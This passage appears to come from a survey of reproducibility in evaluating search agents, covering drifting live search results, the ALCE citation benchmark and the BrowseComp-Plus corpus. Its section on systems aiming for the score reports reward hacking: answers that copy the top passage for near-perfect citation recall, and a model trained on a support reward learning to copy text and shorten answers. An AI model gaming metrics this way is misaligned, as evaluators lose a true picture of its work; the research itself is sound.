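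A second team that repeats a query may not notice that the results have changed, because the search still works. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use live online tools, repeated recorded tool calls and completed 938 of them. Only 33 percent had the same effect as the original call. The rate was 90 percent for software development tools but 19 to 25 percent for scholarly and government sources that rank their search results. Almost all the other calls succeeded but returned something different, and only 0.4 percent failed because of an identifiable fault such as a changed data format.

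### Separating the search engine, the model and the judge

A second run can get a different score even when the search engine returns the same results, because the language model may generate different output or the LLM judge may grade the same answer differently.

Shao and colleagues tried to measure these effects separately. They ran the language model GPT-4.1 twice with the same search tools on 300 questions from 2Wiki, a set of short questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The final answers differed on 88 questions (29.3 percent). They also ran the model twice on two benchmarks that require long answers. An LLM judge's scores differed between runs by 17.1 points on HealthBench, which covers healthcare, and by 9.81 points on ResearchQA, which covers research questions.

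GPT-4.1 then graded one set of answers twice. The total score moved from 67.67 to 66.33 on 2Wiki (a difference of four questions), from 37.67 to 37.51 on HealthBench, and from 66.18 to 66.43 on ResearchQA.

The figures exaggerate how much steadier the judge is than the agent. The judge's figures are totals, so a higher grade on one question can cancel out a lower grade on another. Each question's difference appears to be counted separately in the agent's figures, and two different wrong answers on 2Wiki would count as a difference even though the score would be the same. The agent's total score therefore probably moved by much less than 29.3 points. The second run also searched the live web again, so the 29.3 percent includes changes in the search results as well as variation in the model.

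*ModalSearcher* (2026), a paper on an agent that searches text and images, makes a fairer comparison. It compares the variance in total accuracy across five runs of the agents with the variance when a judge grades one fixed set of outputs five times. Repeated grading generally gave the lower variance, so random variation in the judge is probably not the main reason that scores change, although a judge can still make the same errors each time.

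*TaxoBench* (2026) compared results with and without live search. Each system tried three times to organise research papers into a hierarchy of topics. When the papers were in the prompt, the standard deviation of one main score was at most 0.43 percentage points for all 12 models. Scores varied more when the systems had to find the papers themselves. But o3 and Grok stayed near the top and Qwen and Doubao stayed near the bottom, so a live test can still distinguish strong systems from weak ones.

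The variation in single answers can be serious. Kirsten and colleagues put yes-or-no questions to five systems, then repeated them after five minutes and after 24 hours. Where possible, the researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero. Another language model labelled each answer as affirmative, negative or mixed.

| System | Changed after 5 minutes (%) | Changed after 24 hours (%) |
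|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with an optional search tool | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o Search | 16 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search | 15 | 15 |
| Google AI Overviews | 17 | 16 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 27 | 28 |

The rates after a day are almost the same as after five minutes, so news and edited pages can explain very little of the change. For example, an AI Overview first said, correctly, that the Spanish province of Soria does not border Navarre. Five minutes later it said that Soria does border Navarre, and it repeated the error the next day.

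Randomness in the model explains some of the changes between repeated queries. GPT-4o with the optional search tool changed 18 percent of its answers after five minutes at its default temperature, twice as many as at a temperature of zero. Some of the recorded changes may also be labelling errors, or small shifts in wording that moved an answer from "affirmative" to "mixed".

### Stable scores from different sources

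Kirsten and colleagues found that the answers covered much the same topics in September as they had two months earlier, even though many of the links were new. This is reassuring for someone who wants a general overview. But the measure is coarse, because two answers can cover the same topics and still disagree about the facts, like the contradictory answers about Soria, which both discuss its borders.

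Badshah and colleagues tested a method closer to benchmark scoring, in which an LLM judge decides whether a short factual answer is correct without seeing a reference answer. The judge first relies on what it learned in training. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web, reads the top three results and judges again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict.

The method aims to keep the judge's error rate below a chosen target. Badshah and colleagues take questions with known answers and look for the thresholds of uncertainty that let the judge give the most verdicts without exceeding the target. To allow for luck, they use an upper bound on the error rate instead of the observed rate. If the judge makes 10 errors in 100 verdicts, for instance, the 95 percent upper bound is about 16 percent. Those thresholds would be acceptable for a target of 20 percent but not for one of 15 percent.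 In symbols, if *R* is the true error rate among the verdicts given and *α* is the target, the aim is

Pr(*R* ≤ *α*) ≥ 0.95.

When they searched again three months later, Badshah and colleagues kept the old thresholds and gave the judge the new results.

| Target error 20% | Original search | Three months later |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, errors among verdicts (%) | 16 | 15 |
| TriviaQA, questions with a verdict (%) | 100 | 100 |
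| HotpotQA, errors among verdicts (%) | 18 | 18 |
| HotpotQA, questions with a verdict (%) | 74 | 72 |

The error rate also stayed below the target at the other four levels tested, from 5 to 25 percent. On average, slightly more than one of the top three pages had changed, but the quality of the evidence apparently stayed the same.

The mathematical guarantee does not cover this result because its proof assumes that the same question always retrieves the same evidence, whereas live search results can change. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and advise recalibrating if the quality of the evidence changes substantially. They showed that the error rate held up in practice, but only with one main combination of models and two sets of questions.

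TriviaQA (2017) and HotpotQA (2018) favoured stable results. They mostly ask about settled facts that appear on many pages, so one good source can replace another. The verdicts that the judge reached without searching stayed the same by design. The error rate can also stay the same when individual verdicts change, if the judge corrects some earlier mistakes but makes as many new ones. Questions about current events, or about facts that only one or two pages mention, could well give a different result.

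Changing another part of the system can also have little effect on the average score. Shao and colleagues replaced the commercial service that their agent used to read web pages with an open-source program. The average score across four benchmarks rose from 65.5 to 66.0, and no benchmark's score changed by more than about a point.

Whether changed sources matter therefore depends on what the evaluation measures. A later team may find a similar share of correct answers to settled questions even if the answers come from quite different pages. But citation recall and precision depend on the sources themselves, so someone has to check the new citations even when the answer has barely changed. For the deep research system whose reports shared almost no citations, that would mean checking nearly 80 pages after every run.

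### One agent on three search APIs

*Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* repeated the same 100 questions across three commercial search APIs (Brave, Tavily and Firecrawl) rather than across dates. Each test used the same agent, which ran on the language model GPT-5.4, with the same prompt, limit of ten rounds and program for reading pages. The questions came from SealQA-Hard, a set of 254 difficult questions for which search results tend to conflict or be unhelpful.

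| | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 100 | 25 | 25 | 26 |
| Questions with enough evidence in the search results | 30 | 16 | 16 |
| Questions with enough evidence in results or opened pages | 33 | 24 | 19 |
| Questions on which the agent tried to open a page | 65 | 76 | 81 |

The agent answered nearly the same number of questions correctly with each search provider, but with Brave it had enough evidence before opening any page for almost twice as many questions as with the others. This advantage may come partly from quantity, since Brave's results contained nearly three times as much text per question as Firecrawl's.

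According to the study, its results don't establish that the three APIs are equally accurate. It estimated the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing 100 questions at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference between two APIs each time. The middle 95 percent of these differences run from −9 to 9 questions for Brave minus Tavily and from −10 to 8 for Brave minus Firecrawl.

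Both intervals include zero, so the data are compatible with no difference. But they are also compatible with Brave answering nine more or nine fewer questions correctly than Tavily, which is more than a third of the 25 that each got right. To show equivalence, researchers would have to choose a difference small enough to ignore, say three points, and show that the whole interval lay between −3 and 3. The width of such an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so making this one three times narrower would take about 900 questions, and SealQA-Hard has only 254.

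The agent also answered different questions correctly with different APIs. It got 10 questions right with all three, 12 with exactly two, 22 with exactly one and 56 with none. Choosing the right API for each question would therefore have produced 44 correct answers, compared with 26 for the best single API.

Some of this disagreement probably has nothing to do with the APIs. The comparison uses one run per API, and the agent might have solved different questions in two runs with the same API, as GPT-4.1 presumably did on 2Wiki. The runs also took place at different times, one after another on the morning of 17 May 2026, and each took only 30 to 40 minutes. Running every API twice would have shown much more clearly how many of the 34 questions that some runs solved and others missed depended on the provider.

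The traces suggest that accuracy can also stay the same when the evidence differs because the agent often fails to use what it finds. In 57 of the Brave runs, 56 of the Tavily runs and 53 of the Firecrawl runs, the agent answered wrongly even though the text of the correct answer appeared in its results or pages. Matching text does not prove that the page answered the question, but some cases are clear. On a question about national borders, the agent followed the top result, which favoured Canada and the United States, although lower results had kept the key word "continuous" and named Kazakhstan and Russia. The same pages in a different order might have led to a different answer.

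### Losing access to a search service

Providers can also close a service altogether. Microsoft scheduled the retirement of its Bing Search APIs, including all existing instances, for 11 August 2025. This ended access to the search service that WebGPT used, less than four years after Nakano and colleagues described the system.

Microsoft recommended that customers move to Grounding with Bing Search, which lets agents on its Azure cloud service use current web data as they write. Because the new product works as part of Microsoft's agent service, a team that used it to replace the API in a system like WebGPT would change the system's design as well as its search service.

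A second team can still rerun the searches and compare scores when a provider's results drift, but if the provider closes, the team has to choose another. It then cannot tell whether a different score comes from the provider, the date or an error in the original work. The risk is greater when several studies rely on one intermediary. Shao and colleagues, Badshah and colleagues and the study of changing pages all used Serper, so if it closed or lost access to Google's results, nobody could repeat any of those searches in the same way.

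### Keeping the search results

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents DiscoBench, a benchmark of 211 questions that tests whether agents ask the user for clarification when a question is ambiguous. All the agents run live searches through Tavily, which does not disclose its index or ranking method. Tao and colleagues therefore say that a DiscoBench score is an average over Tavily's possible states, not a fixed property of the model. They recommend testing all the agents within one short period, then saving and releasing the raw search results where possible.

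The first recommendation can be hard to follow because providers limit simultaneous conversations. In the paper's own tests, the limit was five for models such as Claude Opus 4.7, but 300 for most of the others. Small differences in scores should also be read with caution. The three best models scored 43.1, 40.8 and 39.8 percent, so about seven questions separated first place from third, and another day's search results might be enough to change the order.

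Tao and colleagues argue that the questions remain answerable because their answers don't change over time and appear in widely indexed sources. This is plausible, and Badshah and colleagues' results on settled facts support it. But an answerable question can still become harder if the useful page drops from second to eighth in the search results.

Saving the results at least shows what evidence an agent had. *VistaHop* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search with images, records the provider, query and time of each text search, along with the rank, address, title and snippet of each result, because Serper does not identify which version of the ranking produced a list. With such a log, another team can check whether a wrong answer came from poor search results or from the model's failure to use good ones.

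*SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark that scores how dangerous models' answers to scientific questions are, goes further and releases the complete search responses. Its evaluation program works as follows:

1. It combines the query, the search settings and a cut-off date of 15 April 2026 into a unique key.
2. It looks for a saved response under that key.
3. If there is one, it uses that response. If not, it searches the live web and saves the result.

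Anyone rescoring the original answers can therefore use the original evidence without paying for searches. This makes the published scores much easier to check, although the LLM judge still has to produce the same queries and verdicts.

The saved results are less useful for testing a new model. *SciHazard* bases some of its queries on claims in the answer it is scoring. A new answer will contain new claims, so the program will have to search the live web for at least some of them. The cut-off date excludes pages published later, but it does not restore the old ranking or undo edits to older pages. The problem is greater when the system being tested is itself a search agent, because it writes its own queries from the first step, and a log of another agent's searches contains results only for the queries that agent sent.

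Some teams also do not feel free to release their logs, which is why *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence* came without its raw search results. Publishing only the addresses, ranks and dates would reproduce much less of other people's text, but a second team would have to fetch the pages again, and some would have changed.

A search service could solve most of this by keeping old versions of its index. *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) discusses why this matters to professionals such as people who write systematic medical reviews, who publish their search strategies and expect them to return a fixed set of results. It describes a system, built by Staudinger and colleagues in 2024, that time-stamps every version of its index so that users can repeat an old query on the old version and get the same ranked list. Neither Serper nor Tavily offers anything comparable, so a team that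 wants a new agent to search the same material as an old one has to keep the documents and run the retriever itself.

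## The ALCE benchmark: open corpora and automatic citation scores

ALCE (Automatic LLMs' Citation Evaluation) uses saved document collections and open retrievers instead of a commercial search engine, and it scores answers with programs instead of human raters. Gao and colleagues call it the first reproducible benchmark for automatically evaluating text with citations. Researchers still use it, although the models in its first results are long out of date.

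### Questions, documents and correctness

ALCE has three sets of questions, drawn at random from older datasets.

| Set | Type of question | Documents | An answer is correct to the extent that it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | Ambiguous factual questions | Wikipedia, December 2018 (21 million passages) | contains the expected short answers word for word |
| QAMPARI | Questions that ask for a list | The same copy of Wikipedia | lists the expected items |
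| ELI5 | How, why and what questions from Reddit | Sphere, a web collection (899 million passages) | establishes three claims taken from a Reddit answer |

Each set nominally has 1,000 questions, but later papers report only 948 for ASQA. The earlier question about when the US broke away from England comes from ASQA and is ambiguous because the answer could be the date of the declaration of independence or of the peace treaty. A typical QAMPARI question asks which films the actress Gong Li appeared in, and QAMPARI questions have 13 correct answers on average. ELI5 includes questions such as how student loans affect getting a mortgage.

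Sphere is a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Gao and colleagues removed all Reddit pages from it, presumably because the ELI5 reference answers come from Reddit. They kept the passages in both collections short because short passages are easier for people to check than the whole web pages that commercial systems cite.

For ASQA, a program looks for each expected short answer, or a listed alternative such as another spelling, in the system's text. For QAMPARI, it compares the system's list of answers with the reference list and gives full recall for any five correct items, since users often want only a few examples. A system that lists ten films, five of them correct, gets 100 percent recall and 50 percent precision.

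Exact matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it rejects some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones. *Transparentize the Internal and External Knowledge Utilization in LLMs with Trustworthy Citation* (2025) argues that nobody can list every acceptable wording, and that a response may mention the expected answer while giving a different one. For example, a search for the date would accept "Congress did not declare independence on July 2, 1776."

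ELI5 has no short answers to match, so Gao and colleagues used an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, to derive three claims from each Reddit answer. The benchmark then uses TRUE, an open entailment model, to test whether the system's answer establishes each claim. Gao and colleagues checked 120 of the claims by hand and found 112 relevant and faithful to the original answer. TRUE's verdicts matched their own on 80 percent of 120 answer-claim pairs.

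They preferred this method to ROUGE-L, the word-overlap score, because ROUGE-L is easy to game. Returning the top passage scored 19.1 on ROUGE-L, almost as much as ChatGPT's 20.6, but only 3.0 on the claims, compared with ChatGPT's 12.0.

ALCE also measures fluency with MAUVE, which compares the distribution of generated texts with that of human-written texts. MAUVE is sensitive to text length, so ALCE uses it mainly as a sanity check.

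### Citation recall and precision

ALCE treats each sentence as a statement, or each list item in QAMPARI. Let *C* be the set of passages that a statement *s* cites, and let φ(*p*, *s*) be 1 if TRUE judges that text *p* establishes *s*, and 0 otherwise. The recall of a statement is

recall(*s*) = 1 if *C* is not empty and φ(*C*, *s*) = 1, and 0 otherwise,

where φ(*C*, *s*) means that TRUE reads all the cited passages together. The citation recall of an answer is the average over its statements.

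Precision applies to each citation separately. A citation *c* is irrelevant if both of these conditions hold:

- φ(*c*, *s*) = 0, so the passage does not establish the statement alone.
- φ(*C* without *c*, *s*) = 1, so the other passages establish it without *c*.

A citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant, and 0 otherwise. The citation precision of an answer is the average score of its citations.

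Suppose an answer makes three statements. The first cites passage 1, which supports it. The second cites nothing. The third is "The United States declared independence in July 1776 and signed a peace treaty in 1783", and it cites passages 2, 4 and 5. Passage 4 covers the declaration, passage 5 covers the treaty, and passage 2 is about something else.

| Statement | Passages cited | Recall | Citations that count |
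|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | None | 0 | None to score |
| 3 | 2, 4 and 5 | 1 | 2 of 3 |

Passage 2 is irrelevant because it does not support the third statement on its own, and the statement is still supported without it. Passages 4 and 5 are relevant because removing either would leave half of the statement unsupported. Citation recall is 2/3 and citation precision is 3/4.

The rule allows some redundancy. If two passages each fully support a statement, neither meets the first condition, so both count. Gao and colleagues wanted this because people often cite several sources for an important claim, such as medical advice.

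The rule goes wrong when a passage supports only part of a statement. Suppose passage 2 says that the United States declared independence in 1776, without giving the month. A reader would accept this as partial support, but passage 2 still meets both conditions for being irrelevant, so precision stays at 3/4 when it should be 4/4. If passage 2 also gave the month, removing either passage 2 or passage 4 would leave the statement supported. The rule would then mark both as irrelevant, and precision would fall to 2/4 even though the statement needs one of them.

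Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the rule overlooks partial support. Raters in the audit by Liu and colleagues could choose "partial support" as a separate verdict, but in 2023 no model could identify partial support reliably, and ChatGPT did it poorly when prompted.

### The check against people

To test the automatic scores, Gao and colleagues paid workers to judge answers to 100 questions sampled from ASQA and ELI5. The answers came from ChatGPT with five passages, ChatGPT with the same setup but choosing the best of four answers, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model. This table compares the citation recall scores.

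| Citation recall (%) | ASQA, people | ASQA, automatic | ELI5, people | ELI5, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 74.7 | 75.3 | 50.8 | 52.8 |
| ChatGPT, best of four | 79.3 | 83.9 | 59.7 | 63.0 |
| Vicuna-13B | 51.6 | 50.3 | 13.4 | 13.6 |

Human raters and the automatic scores put the three systems in the same order on both sets. However, three systems can be ordered in only six ways, and Vicuna was so far behind that almost any sensible measure would have put it last. The test is good evidence that ALCE can separate strong systems from weak ones, but little evidence that it can rank systems a few points apart.

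Individual automatic judgments matched the human ones 85.1 percent of the time for recall (Cohen's kappa 0.698) and 77.6 percent of the time for precision (kappa 0.525). Agreement was lower for precision partly because of the problem with partial support. The workers agreed with only 66.1 percent of the program's judgments that a citation was irrelevant, but with 84.2 percent of its judgments that a statement was insufficiently supported, so a low recall score is a more reliable sign of bad citations than a low precision score.

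The workers also rated how useful each answer was, from 1 to 5. The systems' averages ranged only from 3.7 to 3.9 on ASQA and from 3.5 to 3.6 on ELI5, although Vicuna's citations were far worse than ChatGPT's. Gao and colleagues found that nearly all the answers were fluent and on topic, although their accuracy varied. ALCE uses correctness as a stand-in for usefulness, which is hard to automate. The usefulness ratings are too close together to test that choice, so the human evaluation supports ALCE's citation scores but not the benchmark as a whole.

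Fierro, Amplayo and colleagues (2024) later had people judge some of the same public answers for *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations*. They found full support for 76.5 percent of ChatGPT's sentences and 44.0 percent of Vicuna's. The original human scores, averaged over ASQA and ELI5, are about 63 and 33 percent. ChatGPT scores higher than Vicuna in both evaluations, but the later scores are more than ten points higher for each model. One possible reason is that the second team seems to have judged only sentences with citations, whereas ALCE counts an uncited sentence as a failure.

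### What happens when systems aim for the score

The best-of-four system had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On ASQA this raised the automatic score by 8.6 points, from 75.3 to 83.9, but human-rated recall by only 4.6, from 74.7 to 79.3. Some of the chosen answers had better citations, but others were probably chosen because TRUE had wrongly marked one of their statements as supported.

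On ELI5 the gain in human ratings was much closer to the automatic one, 8.9 points compared with 10.2. Citation precision, which the system did not use to choose answers, rose by similar amounts on ASQA, 6.4 points in the automatic scores and 5.3 in the human ratings. The sample was small and Gao and colleagues give no margins of error for these differences, so the proportions are rough. But one would expect this pattern when a system directly optimises an imperfect score.

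They also tried two ways of cheating on ASQA. Returning the whole top passage with a citation to itself gave a citation recall of 99.4 percent, and returning only its first two sentences gave 98.7 percent. The two-sentence version scored just 18.9 for correctness, against 40.4 for ChatGPT. The whole passage was harder to detect because it scored 35.1 for correctness. Only its fluency score was clearly too low, at 20.8 against ChatGPT's 66.6, so ALCE relies on fluency, which it treats as a sanity check, to detect this trick.

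A model can learn much the same trick in training without anyone intending it. Pham, Vu and colleagues (*Copying Is Not Grounding*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on questions from ASQA and another dataset, supplying ALCE's top five passages with each ASQA question. The reward was the share of the model's sentences that the passages supported, which is close to citation recall but does not require citations.

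| On ASQA | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences (%) | 87.1 | 98.9 |
| Text copied from the passages (%) | 38.8 | 72.8 |
| Average length (words) | 74 | 14 |
| Expected short answers included (%) | 45.5 | 27.6 |

The reason is simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the share of the model's own sentences that the passages support, *c* the share of its copied sentences that they support, and *ρ* the proportion of sentences it copies. The reward is then

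*R* = *a* + *ρ*(*c* − *a*).

The passages nearly always support copied sentences, so *c* is larger than *a* and the reward rises with every sentence the model copies. If *a* were 85 percent and *c* were 98 percent, a model could gain up to 13 points by copying, without making its own sentences more reliable.

Penalising copying made the model copy less, but it then declined to answer 64.5 percent of the questions. Pham and colleagues got better results by rewarding only sentences that the model wrote itself, that added information beyond the question and that the passages supported. ALCE's correctness score did reveal the original failure, but the share of supported sentences alone would have made the system look almost perfect.

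Competitors in CheckThat! 2026, a shared task on writing fact-checking articles, also designed their systems around citation scores derived from ALCE's. The task's precision rule is stricter than ALCE's and gives credit only if every cited page is necessary. The system in *SourceMinds at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) adds citations to uncited sentences and removes redundant ones. It raised citation recall from the baseline's 0.240 to 0.339 and precision from 0.223 to 0.337, but its articles matched the human-written ones less well than the baseline's did (0.245 against 0.298). *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) explains that citing one page per sentence avoids the risk of losing precision, whether or not a reader would want a second source.

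### Correct answers without retrieval

The 2023 scores are now mainly of historical interest, but one result still matters for interpreting the benchmark. Besides systems that read retrieved passages, Gao and colleagues tested ChatGPT without any passages. After ChatGPT generated an answer, a program cited the closest of the top 100 passages for each sentence.

| Correctness / citation recall (%) | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
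|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, five passages | 40.4 / 73.6 | 20.8 / 20.5 | 12.0 / 51.1 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 38.3 / 26.7 | 32.9 / 10.0 | 18.6 / 15.5 |
| GPT-4, 20 passages | 44.4 / 73.0 | 29.6 / 27.4 | 18.3 / 48.5 |

On ELI5, ChatGPT scored 18.6 for correctness without retrieval and only 12.0 with it. This seems to be mainly because BM25 found poor passages. The top five supported only 9.6 percent of the expected claims, and even the top 100 supported only 31.8 percent. Gao and colleagues also read some of the outputs and found that irrelevant passages easily distracted the model. When they gave ChatGPT the five most useful passages from the top 100, its score rose to 21.3, higher than without retrieval.

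The QAMPARI result is also partly due to the number of items ChatGPT listed. It averaged 17 per question without passages and five with them, so it had more chances to reach five correct ones without passages. A slightly smaller share of its items was correct without passages, 19.8 percent against 20.8.

The ELI5 result does not seem to be a fluke. *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports similar correctness scores for ChatGPT, 18.8 without retrieval and 12.5 with it.

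ALCE's correctness scores don't depend on where an answer came from. Song, Sim and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions* that this rewards models for relying on memory. If a question has four expected answers and the passages contain only two of them, a model that keeps to the passages can score at most 50 percent, while one that also supplies the other two from memory can score 100 percent.

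They therefore count only the expected answers that the passages support, and give a model credit for declining to answer when the passages support none. By their count, only 610 of the 948 ASQA questions, 295 of the 1,000 QAMPARI questions and 207 of the 1,000 ELI5 questions can be answered from the top five passages. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method of Huang, Feng and colleagues nevertheless answered every ELI5 question.

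Whether this is a fault depends on what the evaluation is for. A user who only wants a correct answer may not care whether it came from memory, and Song and colleagues accept that many applications should use what the model already knows. But a user who wants to check the answer needs a source, and without retrieval, ChatGPT's citations fully supported fewer than one in six of its sentences on ELI5. ALCE reports both correctness and citation scores, so readers can see the trade-off as long as they don't treat correctness as a measure of how well a system uses its documents.

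### Later uses and criticisms

ALCE is one of only two evaluation frameworks that Schreieder and colleagues found in more than one of the 134 papers they reviewed. The other, G-Eval, is a general method for grading text with a language model.

Much of the work that uses ALCE is about making small models cite better. Huang, Feng and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters to pick out supporting quotations before writing, and its citation scores were higher than ChatGPT's. Fierro and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters to plan its answer as a series of questions. On ELI5, it scored 60.9 on a combination of citation recall and precision, compared with 50.5 for ChatGPT. But its correctness was only 5.2, less than half of ChatGPT's, so the citation score alone would again be misleading.

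Researchers still use ALCE. *C²-Cite* (2026) uses it as the main benchmark for a method based on Llama3-8B. *FineRef* (2026) still compares its results with the 2023 scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and adds a correctness score that counts only what the retrieved passages support. *CAGE* (2026) reports separate results for ALCE's answerable and unanswerable questions. A fixed benchmark makes it easy to compare new methods with older models, but beating a model from 2023 is not evidence that a method would improve a current one.

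*The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses ALCE's citation scores to study how citations change when a system shortens its passages, and *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025) extends the scores to sources other than text.

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough criticism of the citation scores in *CiteEval*, arguing that entailment is a poor proxy for citation quality. ALCE checks only the passages an answer cites, so a line from a science-fiction script can get full marks for supporting a statement about inertia even if a physics textbook was also available. A source that supports part of a statement can get no credit even if no better one exists. ALCE also requires a citation for every sentence, including those that repeat the question or draw a conclusion from earlier sentences. In their data, about 13 percent of statements did not come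 from the retrieved passages.

They had trained annotators rate citations from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with automatic scores on 1,000 answers. ALCE-style recall correlated with the ratings of whole answers at 0.22 and ALCE-style precision at 0.17, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Their own method, which has GPT-4o read all the retrieved passages and suggest improvements to the citations, reached 0.67.

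This comparison somewhat favours the new method. The annotators followed the same principles Xu and colleagues built into their score, such as preferring credible sources, whereas ALCE was meant to measure only support. The judge also matters. Another recall score that used GPT-4o and did not penalise sentences that need no citation reached 0.53, so much of the improvement does not depend on the new method's editing steps. The low correlations are still a good reason not to treat ALCE's scores as a general measure of citation quality.

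Replacing the entailment model is hard because a scorer that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026) tested eight automatic scorers against human labels. They measured AUROC, the probability that a scorer ranks a randomly chosen supported statement above an unsupported one. One entailment model (not TRUE) scored 0.90 on short claims in one dataset but 0.53, barely better than guessing, on a dataset of long answers. Two other models trained for similar purposes did better on the long answers, scoring 0.72 and 0.85, but none of the eight scorers was among the best on every dataset.

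ALCE's human check covered only two of its three question sets and used answers by 2023 models, so TRUE may not judge the longer or more complex answers of current models equally well. The survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025) describes two alternatives, having a language model judge the support and splitting sentences into separate claims before scoring them. But language models have their own bias. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), when researchers and a language model disagreed about whether sources fully supported a claim, the model was more lenient 85 percent of the time.

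### What another team can still run

Gao and colleagues released their code and data, including the top 100 passages for each question, and anyone can run TRUE, the open model used for scoring. Both were still in use in 2026, when Pham and colleagues trained and tested models on the stored passages and the experiments in *FineRef* used TRUE. OpenAI has withdrawn text-davinci-003 and the version of ChatGPT used in the main experiments. Losing text-davinci-003 does not affect the ELI5 scores, because the claims are part of the released data, but nobody can generate ChatGPT's original answers again.

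While comparable models were available, the results repeated well. Huang, Feng and colleagues report their own figures for ChatGPT with five passages:

| ChatGPT, five passages (%) | ASQA, original | ASQA, second team | ELI5, original | ELI5, second team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 40.4 | 40.4 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Citation recall | 73.6 | 72.8 | 51.1 | 49.4 |
| Citation precision | 72.5 | 69.7 | 50.0 | 47.1 |

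No figure differs by more than three points. This is close to the variation within the original study, where three runs with different random seeds and worked examples gave a standard deviation of 1.1 points for citation recall on ASQA and 4.2 on ELI5. A difference of two or three points between systems on ELI5 may therefore be noise. No second team has confirmed any of the live-search studies this directly.

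Researchers can test a new language model with the stored passages, but testing a new retriever requires the full collection. Wikipedia's 21 million passages are manageable, while Sphere's 899 million are much harder to work with. Huang, Feng and colleagues searched Sphere in 2024 to build their training data, but experiments that reuse the stored passages do not show that the full collection is still easy to obtain.

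Gao and colleagues also tested a version of ChatGPT that could write its own search queries while answering. Its queries often left out context from the question, so the researchers let it search only the 100 passages already retrieved for that question. It still did worse than a version that just read the top five passages, with a citation recall of 58.3 percent on ASQA. An agent that searches well would gain little from this set-up because it could not find passages that the first search missed.

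## Controlled experiments with search agents on fixed web corpora

ALCE's stored passages are too few to test a search agent, which needs a corpus it can search freely. BrowseComp-Plus, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, provides about 100,000 web pages, with human-checked labels showing which pages answer each question. Other researchers have used corpora up to 5,500 times larger. These larger corpora are closer to the real web but often lack the evidence needed to answer a given question.

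### Building BrowseComp-Plus

The questions come from BrowseComp, a 2025 OpenAI benchmark of 1,266 questions whose short answers are easy to check but hard to find. One asks for the title of a publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. The publication has three authors, one of whom was an assistant professor in West Bengal and another of whom has a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*. Someone who knows the title can quickly look up the authors, but the clues hardly suggest what to search for.

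BrowseComp has no documents of its own, so agents have to search the live web. Chen and colleagues built a fixed corpus for it in four steps:

1. They gave each question and its answer to o3, an OpenAI model with web search, and asked for pages that support each clue. o3 failed on 124 questions, because it formatted its output badly or was not confident enough. This left 1,142.
2. They downloaded the pages. If they could not get every page for a question, sometimes because o3 had made up an address, they dropped the question. This removed 137 and left 1,005.
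3. Fourteen university students spent over 400 hours checking these, or about 24 minutes per question. They marked the text that proved each clue and decided whether the pages together answered the whole question. If not, they searched for more evidence for at least 20 minutes before giving up. In the end, 830 questions passed.
4. To collect distracting pages, they had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, such as "What research publications mention cultural traditions?" SerpAPI, a company that sells access to Google's results, returned up to 100 results for each query.

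After duplicates were removed, the corpus had 100,195 documents with an average length of about 5,200 words. Each question has, on average, 6.1 evidence documents, which are the pages needed to answer it, and about 76 distracting ones. On average, 2.9 of the evidence documents are "gold" documents, which contain the answer, though not necessarily word for word. For example, if a question asks how many papers someone has published, that person's list of publications counts as gold.

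As a check, the group discussed ten randomly chosen examples from each student and agreed with over 80 percent of the labels. A student who had made a mistake had to relabel all their earlier examples.

### What the selection left out

The open corpus was therefore built with closed tools, and nobody could rebuild it the same way because o3, GPT-4o and Google's results all change or disappear. This matters less than in live-search studies, since other teams can download the finished corpus. But the benchmark still depends on what those tools produced.

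The process removed 436 questions, about a third of the original set, and these were probably not typical of the whole set. For some, o3 could not find supporting evidence even when it had the answer, and these presumably include some of the hardest questions. Others relied on pages that are hard to download automatically. At the checking stage, the main reason for removal was that the students could not find enough evidence. Chen and colleagues also removed 42 questions that required distances from Google Maps and 13 with ambiguous or multiple answers.

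A few questions were wrong. One asked for a book whose author later returned to acting, but the author and the actor were different people with the same name. Removing such questions improves the benchmark, but it is also narrower because it lacks the map questions, interactive pages, multimedia and PDFs that the software could not read. A high score on BrowseComp-Plus is therefore evidence that an agent can find and combine text, but not that it can use the web in all the ways a person can.

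Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence may favour pages that o3 finds easily. The first version of their paper, from August 2025, contains a possible sign of this. When agents used a dense retriever, on average 91.8 percent of the documents that o3 cited had evidence labels, compared with 83.4 percent for GPT-5 and at most 65 percent for any other model. GPT-5 nevertheless answered more questions correctly than o3. Perhaps o3 cites more carefully, but it would also have an advantage if the labels partly reflect its choice of sources.

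### Separating the retriever from the model

Chen and colleagues tested each model with no retriever, with BM25 and with the dense retriever Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The table shows some of the results.

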